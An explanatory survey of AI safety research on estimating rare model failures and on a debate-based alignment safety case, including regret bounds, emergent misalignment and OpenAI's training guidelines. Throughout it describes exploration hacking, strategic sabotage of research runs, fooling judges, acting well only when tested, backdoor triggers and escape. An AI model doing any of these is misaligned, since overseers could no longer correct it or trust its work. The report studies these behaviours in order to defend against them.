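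Sampling methods are improving too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers the same range of probabilities by breaking a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one input in ten reaches a first score level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, the probability of reaching the ninth is one in a billion, but each step is easy to sample.

### Competing with sampling

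In 2025, the Alignment Research Center narrowed its goal to matching or beating random sampling, as *Competing with sampling* explains. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the analyst knows from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get a $10^{-18}$ probability of catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while finding one catastrophe by random sampling would take about $10^{18}$.

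The Center conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. Under its *matching sampling principle*, each network has an explanation, roughly no longer than its list of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must reason from the network's structure, not just generalise from examples. People may find the explanation as incomprehensible as the weights, since only the algorithm needs to read it. Gross and colleagues, by contrast, hoped that short proofs would reflect human understanding.

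The main published result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Its algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and passes cumulants through it, up to an order chosen for the required accuracy.

They proved that, for sufficiently wide networks with a fixed number of layers, the algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the width. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is $n$ times as long. The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be no larger than about $1/n$ and the non-linear functions to be polynomials, which excludes ReLUs. It also bounds only the average error over random choices of the weights, so an unusual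 network could have a much larger error.

The experiments did use ReLUs, in networks up to 256 units wide. At that width, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. For networks with eight, they were worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but other steps take up most of the current code's running time.

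Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last layer of a four-layer network exceeds 3, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. For events with a probability of about 2 in a million, the algorithm's typical error was under 30%. It beat the alternatives down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million. With 5,695 samples, guessing zero is better than sampling for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,695. The theorem does not cover this test because a threshold is not a polynomial, so the evidence here is experimental.

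All these networks had random, untrained weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, meant to eventually cover any trained network. In *Competing with sampling*, the Center describes a first step towards trained networks, which is a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. The Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the output weights can pick out the combinations of units with the largest high-order cumulants. It had only partly worked out an alternative method. In *returning to arc*, the Center's executive director calls its search for such explanations "an ambitious bet".

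If the method worked on trained networks, developers could also use it during training. Ordinary training may never encounter a one-in-a-billion failure, and so may never correct it. An estimate computed from the weights can include that failure and show how changing each weight would affect its probability. Wu and colleagues used such estimates to train a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

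Using the estimate this way could also make it less reliable. Training would lower the estimated probability of failure, and it could do so by making failures rarer or by making them depend on connections that the estimate leaves out. Someone would need a separate check to tell which had happened.

### Trusting an estimate that is not a bound

A safety case usually needs to show that a failure rate is below some limit. A heuristic estimate of that rate can be too high or too low, and the size of the error depends on connections that nobody has noticed. Noticing one can change an estimate drastically, as the equation $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ shows. Christiano and colleagues treat cubes as if they were scattered at random and find that the equation should almost certainly have a solution in positive whole numbers, although solutions should be very sparse. But any large solution would have to come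 from a smaller one through an algebraic formula. No small solutions exist, so there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

Adding a valid argument can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose a total is the sum of three numbers, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and nothing else is known. The estimate is 0. If someone proves that the first number is $+1$, the estimate rises to 1. If the other two are both $-1$, the true total is $-1$, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. A developer who wanted a low failure estimate could therefore look for valid arguments that lower it and leave out those that raise it. An assessor would need some control over which arguments the analysis includes.

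Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a reasonable procedure for combining such arguments should have, including that an irrelevant argument should not change the result. In 2022, they knew of no procedure with all six. Their simplest method assumes that all the parts of a logic circuit are independent. For one circuit with three inputs, it estimates that the output is 1 for 47% of inputs, but the correct figure is 25%.

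The best argument for trusting estimates like these is their record in mathematics, where they often agree with computed results long before anyone finds a proof. That record may not carry over to neural networks. Unlike the primes, weights are selected by training to behave well on a test, and this selection can create connections that would be very unlikely by chance.

For now, the estimate is hard to use as the prior belief in Zhao and colleagues' calculation, because it gives a failure rate but no level of confidence in that rate. That confidence would have to come from a record of how often similar estimates for similar networks had been too low, and nobody has such a record for trained networks of any practical size.

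### Checking estimates that sampling cannot reach

Wu and Hilton could measure the accuracy of their methods because it is practical to run a small transformer 4.3 billion times. That many runs would be impractical for a large model, and too few to measure a probability of $10^{-12}$.

Engineers could check the method on more common events, but it may be far less accurate for rarer ones, as the coin-flip example shows. Covariance propagation estimates a 2.3% chance that $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ exceeds 2. The true chance is 3.9%, and many engineers would accept that error. But the method's estimate of the chance that $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ exceeds 6 is wrong by a factor of 5,600.

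A search for failures can only show that an estimate of the failure rate is too low. If testers find a thousand different inputs that cause the failure, the total probability of those inputs is a lower limit on the failure rate, so any estimate below it must be wrong. If they find none, the estimate could still be far too low, since they may have searched in the wrong places.

Developers could also test a method on networks whose failure probability is known. For example, they might train a network to misbehave only when three particular words appear in three particular positions. If each word has a probability of $10^{-4}$ in its position and the words are independent, the trigger has a probability of $10^{-12}$. A good method should estimate roughly this probability without being given the trigger. Success would be encouraging, but failures that arise unplanned in training may have a less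 tidy structure than designed ones.

### Who supplies the inputs

Every probability in this section depends on the distribution of inputs, and the probabilities of rare events are especially sensitive to it. In the one-unit example, if the inputs have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, the chance that the output exceeds 6 rises from one in a billion to about 290 in a billion. An analyst who assumed a standard deviation of 1 would therefore greatly underestimate that chance, even with no error in the calculation.

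Developers may be able to write down the exact distribution of inputs for a game or a physical simulation, but nobody can do this for what people will type into a chatbot. Wu and Hilton use random strings of words, which are convenient for calculation but look nothing like real questions. They suggest using a second model to generate more realistic inputs, but the estimate would then apply only to that model's distribution of text. Some users also search for inputs that make a model misbehave, so an input that is extremely rare in any such distribution can become common once somebody publishes it.

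Wu and Hilton also consider a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. They propose a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in use. The estimate would then be hard to interpret, because if realistic inputs make up only $10^{-12}$ of that distribution, a failure probability of $10^{-12}$ could mean that the model fails on all of them. They therefore want a definition of catastrophe strict enough that a model could not meet it by accident, so any probability clearly above zero would be a warning.

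Estimating the probability of a failure also requires a precise definition of that failure, which would probably come from having a second model judge each output, as Gross suggested for proofs. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a more capable model could learn to fool the judge, and the estimate would then leave out the failures the judge misses.

Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, no efficient inspection of the weights can find some planted behaviours, although networks that nobody has tampered with may be easier to analyse. For untampered networks, the Center hopes to build the explanation during training, recording structure as it forms. If this took as much computation as the training, it would double the total computation, which the Center considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. A company with only the finished weights and no record of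 the training could not use this method.

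## What a safety case for an AI trained by debate needs from learning theory

A model that can fool its judge is also a problem during training, because the judge's decisions determine what gets rewarded. Debate is a proposed way to train models whose work people cannot check unaided. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on it. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and they describe their work as the first safety case sketch for advanced AI to use theory about training, rather than test results, as its central evidence.

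### How debate works

Two copies of a model argue about a question, and a human judge decides which one won. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever the winner did. Proponents hope that honest debaters win because exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

The judge has to check only a small part of the argument. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten subclaims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, which makes a million claims at the bottom. The debaters follow one disputed subclaim at each level, so the judge rules on only one of the million. If the conclusion is false, an honest debater who knows where the flaw is can lead the judge to it.

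But sometimes neither debater can find the flaw. In older versions of the game, a debater who could not point to the mistake lost the point, so a dishonest debater could at least force a draw with an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument containing a well-hidden error. Prover-estimator debate, the version Buhl and colleagues have in mind, is designed to make this a losing strategy. One debater, Alice, breaks her conclusion into subclaims, and the other, Bob, gives each a probability. Suppose one of Alice's 100 subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob can give each a probability of 0.99. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all 100 are true is then only 37%, so he has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the error.

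The same arithmetic can make a true conclusion look unlikely. If Bob lowers his probability for each subclaim from 0.999 to 0.99, the probability of a conclusion that needs all 100 subclaims drops from 90% to 37%. The theorems therefore assume *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the result. Arguments with several independent pieces of evidence are more stable. If a conclusion needs only three of five independent experiments to be right, its probability stays above 99.8% even when the probability of each experiment being right drops from 0.99 to 0.95. Buhl and colleagues say that the game returns no answer to unstable questions, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

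### Four claims

The sketch concerns a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, on a task that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They mainly fear sabotage, such as a paper with faked results. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and they divide the argument into four claims:

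| Claim | Theorems | Evidence from experiments | Assumptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training has come close to the game's equilibrium | Suitable debaters exist | Reward has stopped improving | The model has not avoided better strategies |
| Near equilibrium, at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of answers are wrong | Debate approximates a full examination of the argument | Human judges do well in trial debates | Stability; the full examination finds the truth |
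| In use, the error rate stays below $\varepsilon$ | Regret bounds, for simpler learners | Retraining works as planned | Retraining keeps up with new inputs |
| The setting tolerates that many errors | A calculation from the error rate | Experts have looked for ways to cause harm | Separate runs cannot coordinate |

An equilibrium here is a pair of policies that neither debater can improve on alone. The "full examination" is a hypothetical process that expands every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each one, which has far too many steps to run in practice. The theorem shows that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process. Those answers depend on judges' verdicts, so the theorem does not establish that they are true.

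Random mistakes by judges should average out in training, but systematic ones do not. If judges favour the more confident of two answers on 2% of questions, regardless of which is correct, the equilibrium answer to those questions is the more confident one, and further training makes the model give it more reliably. Buhl and colleagues expect ensuring good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case. Another model would also have to simulate the judges during training, and it could do so inaccurately.

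### When training only looks finished

UK AISI calls this kind of argument an *asymptotic guarantee*, meaning a proof that a system will meet its specification if the training process has enough resources, such as time, network capacity and good human data. A real training run stops at some point, so developers also need evidence that it got close enough.

The proof that a suitable estimator exists helps little with this. According to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the proof depends on an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially, and UK AISI's researchers suspect that this is unavoidable. Buhl and colleagues point to efficient methods for finding equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table of moves and payoffs, which they call weak evidence that training could find the equilibrium in debate. Debate is far too large for such a table, since a vocabulary of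 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ statements of 100 tokens.

A debater's reward can stop rising even when a better strategy exists. Suppose the debater's usual strategy earns an average reward of 0.6, and another would earn 1, but the debater tries it only once in a billion debates. In a million training debates, there is a 99.9% chance that the better strategy never appears. Training cannot reinforce a strategy that never appears, so the reward levels off at 0.6, just as it would if no better strategy existed.

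This can happen by accident, or the model can deliberately avoid a strategy to keep training from reinforcing it, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. A debater might, for example, hold back a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that the model is not giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. They consider this easier than proving that a model is not scheming, because reward is a number and scheming is hard to define.

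They do not know how to get such a guarantee. One idea is to let a weaker, trusted model make 100 attempts at each debate and keep the best. If those best attempts earn a reward of 0.8 and the stronger model is stuck at 0.6, the stronger model is probably missing a better strategy. If they earn less than 0.6, we learn little, because the weaker model may be unable to find the better strategy. Another idea is to freeze Alice, train Bob further, and see whether Alice's reward falls.

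Such tests measure only behaviour, and Buhl and colleagues "strongly expect that novel whitebox techniques will be necessary". Their suggestions include the Alignment Research Center's heuristic explanations and measurements based on singular learning theory. Pfau says in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that results capable of ruling out exploration hacking are still far off.

### Regret and retraining

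After deployment, the agent's inputs will differ from those in training. It might also behave well only while it believes it is being trained. Bounds for changed conditions, like the one for the runway detector, require knowing how far the inputs have shifted. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train the agent during deployment instead. Debate would evaluate every answer and action, and the developers would regularly update the agent with the same rewards as before.

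Theory about this kind of *online* training usually concerns *regret*, the learner's total loss over $T$ decisions minus the total loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight. In the standard case, the learner has weights $w_t$, suffers a loss $\ell_t(w_t)$, and takes a step of size $\eta$ against the gradient $g_t$. Let $u$ be the best fixed weights, $G$ the largest possible gradient and $D$ the largest distance between permitted weights. Each step changes the squared distance to $u$ as follows:

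$$\|w_{t+1}-u\|^2 \;\le\; \|w_t-u\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(w_t-u) + \eta^2G^2.$$

If every loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, then $\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(u)$ is at most $g_t\cdot(w_t-u)$. Adding up all $T$ steps cancels the intermediate distances and leaves

$$\text{Regret} \;\le\; \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\, G^2T}{2} \;=\; DG\sqrt{T} \qquad\text{for}\quad \eta=\frac{D}{G\sqrt T}.$$

In units where $DG=1$, the loss from any one decision can exceed the best policy's by at most 1. Over a million decisions, the total excess loss is at most 1,000, an average of 0.001 per decision. The proof doesn't require the inputs to be independent or to come from a fixed distribution, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks them. However, the bound only compares the learner with the best *fixed* policy. If conditions change so much that every fixed policy does badly, the learner can have low regret and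 still do badly.

For a deep network, this is an analogy and not a theorem, because the losses are not convex. Debate also introduces errors of its own. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a full version of their case could aim for a regret of order

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T,$$

where $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost and $k$ is the delay before retraining. Take $\rho = k = 1$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.001$, and ignore constant factors. Over a million decisions, both terms equal 1,000. Over 100 million, the first is 10,000 and the second is 100,000. Retraining makes the first term negligible on average, but the second stays at 0.001 per decision for as long as the system runs, because retraining cannot correct mistakes that the rewards do not penalise.

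### A thousand errors

An error rate of 0.001 over a million decisions means 1,000 errors. Suppose the million decisions make up 1,000 research runs of 1,000 decisions each, and sabotaging a run takes 50 wrong decisions. If the errors fall at random, the chance that any given run contains 50 of them is below $10^{-60}$. A system that chooses where its errors fall can sabotage 20 runs and make no errors in the other 980. The error rate is 0.001 in both cases, so a bound on the error rate cannot distinguish them. UK AISI acknowledges that standard learning theory treats failures as randomly distributed, whereas a sufficiently advanced model could control them strategically.

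Buhl and colleagues respond by assuming the worst about every error and choosing a *low-stakes* setting, where a few decisions cannot do much damage. Their proposed evidence includes a calculation of how many bad actions to expect. But a system that averages one error per run could still make 50 in a single run, so the case needs a limit on the number of errors in each run.

Retraining could supply part of that limit. If the convex theorem applied and the model updated after every decision, regret within a run of 1,000 decisions would be at most $\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 32$, which is too little for sabotage in this example. This bound covers only errors that debate penalises, so errors that debate misses could still accumulate within a run.

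Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over several runs. But the agent might interfere with the reset, and copies with the same weights might make matching choices without communicating. A version of the model trained as a checker would also debate the finished paper several times, and the developers would use the paper only if it passed every time. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate and the debates are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of passing three. Repeating the debate doesn't help if the paper passes because all the judges share a bias.

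Stakes are not always low, since a single action may be enough to let a model escape. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying debate to candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, and generating many candidates to reduce the risk further. The weakness of generating many candidates is that they come from one model and may share a flaw.

Abstention is another option. Suppose the system declines 5% of its million decisions, including 900 of the 1,000 it would have got wrong. It then makes 100 errors in 950,000 decisions, about a tenth of the original rate. This works when the system is honestly uncertain, but a system making an error deliberately would not abstain on that decision. AISI also points out that abstaining removes the model's answers to the hardest questions from its training. AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda calls for methods that let a model abstain while keeping regret bounded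 and teaching the overseer as much as possible.

In reply to a reader of UK AISI's post, a member of the AISI team described a different approach. It is to assume that judges are wrong on some unknown fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and to design the game to detect whether an adversary could reverse the answer by choosing which questions the judges get wrong. If so, the game reports uncertainty. This still needs an assumption about people, but a weaker one than assuming their errors are unbiased.

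Some harm would not count as error. Pfau describes a model that gives only reasonable answers but consistently steers researchers away from one line of work, or leaves openings in their code for later attacks. His team is looking for ways to make a model choose unpredictably among equally good answers.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

All of this assumes that errors are confined to particular questions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a fault learned on one kind of question can spread to others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the problem. On eight selected open-ended questions about other subjects, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to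 these questions.

In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the effect depended on what the request implied about the assistant's intentions. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. Those models were broadly misaligned only when the trigger appeared, so tests without it would have missed the problem.

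Later work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with bad medical advice and in models with as few as half a billion weights. They also found a direction in one misaligned model's internal activity that, when removed from models fine-tuned on other data, suppressed their misalignment. Researchers at OpenAI identified internal features associated with malicious characters, and found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the misalignment. On this account, the model already represents such characters from its original training, and narrow fine-tuning makes one of them more active. This explanation is plausible, but researchers developed it after seeing the result. AISI likewise calls most explanations of other failures on unfamiliar inputs "post-hoc stories".

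A generalisation bound for the coding task could have correctly guaranteed that the model would write insecure code for new requests like those in training, but it would not have covered questions about other subjects, so it would have given no warning of how the model answered them. Debate training could similarly have effects outside the scope of a bound. If judges consistently reward misleading answers on one topic, those answers count towards $\varepsilon'$ in the safety case, but rewarding them might also change how the model behaves elsewhere. Continued debate would penalise the new behaviour where judges can recognise it, but no existing theory predicts how much would remain.

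### Questions still open

AISI's agenda frames many of these gaps as research questions, including whether researchers can use learning theory to detect that debaters are stuck at a local optimum, and whether some learning rate guarantees that debate training reaches an honest equilibrium. It also calls for limits on what a system can do in the fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases where it fails, and on how fast a model forgets its safety training when developers fine-tune it further.

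One question concerns traps, which are mistakes that nobody can undo. Suppose a safe locks permanently after one wrong password. A learner who doesn't know the password will probably lock it on the first try and lose every later reward, while the best policy in hindsight opens it every time. Regret then grows in proportion to $T$, so average regret never falls. AISI asks for an algorithm that keeps average regret shrinking even with traps, and even when the true environment is not among those the learner considered. As the safe example shows, no algorithm can do this without further assumptions, so much of the work is finding assumptions weak enough to hold in practice.

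AISI also asks for a PAC-Bayes or compression bound on the probability that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) still works. The compression bound on harmful answers already needed far too many labelled examples to be practical, and an attacker's prompts would not come from the distribution such a bound assumes.

Since the sketch appeared, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) have published prover-estimator debate. Their theorems show that, at equilibrium, the prover's claims are correct most of the time. UK AISI lists as open problems that the estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and that the prover must estimate probabilities accurately enough to know which subclaim to pursue. The theorems also assume that everyone knows which parts of an argument are unstable, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. They give no guarantee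 for questions with no perfect answer, and UK AISI would like a definition of honesty under which the model at least gives its best guess.

### Is such a guarantee worth pursuing?

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, "even in theory". He opposes a plan under which companies could continue as long as outside auditors accepted their safety cases. With no agreed standard and strong pressure to continue, he expects auditors to approve dangerous models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases from the standpoint of established safety engineering, where a safety case guides design throughout a system's life. It finds that alignment safety cases mostly try to justify a system after its developers have built it.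 Experimental results also give sceptics some support. Buhl and colleagues report that debate has helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but that this benefit has not carried over to settings where the debaters had little or no such advantage.

Supporters reply that the alternatives are worse. UK AISI argues that experiments on today's models may reveal too little about future ones, while full formal verification may be unachievable. A theorem about equilibrium would reduce the task from anticipating every kind of bad behaviour to checking whether training had converged on a good objective. Long (2026), a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that anyone who applies conventional safety engineering to highly capable AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems, so even people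 who would prefer to avoid theory need it. Buhl and colleagues add that several imperfect arguments might together make a decent case if they are independent.

The two sides disagree more about what to do in the meantime than about the evidence. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". Westover wants a science of risk assessment, but he wants companies to slow down without waiting for it. On present evidence, the sceptics are right that debate cannot yet justify deploying a dangerous model. That does not count against the research, and the safety case sketch has made it much clearer which results are missing.

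### What OpenAI asks for

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines mainly recommend engineering and management controls. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models that exploit flaws in their tasks, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions there. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, keep tamper-proof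 records and monitor agents live. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers, each with a veto, should review the safety case, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

The published accounts of these guidelines mention no convergence proof, exploration guarantee or regret bound. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so the debate sketch's claims about deployment fall outside them. OpenAI had halted reinforcement learning on its most capable models after a security failure. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that it resumed on 1 October with added safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, says that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research and relies heavily on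 security and sandboxing instead.
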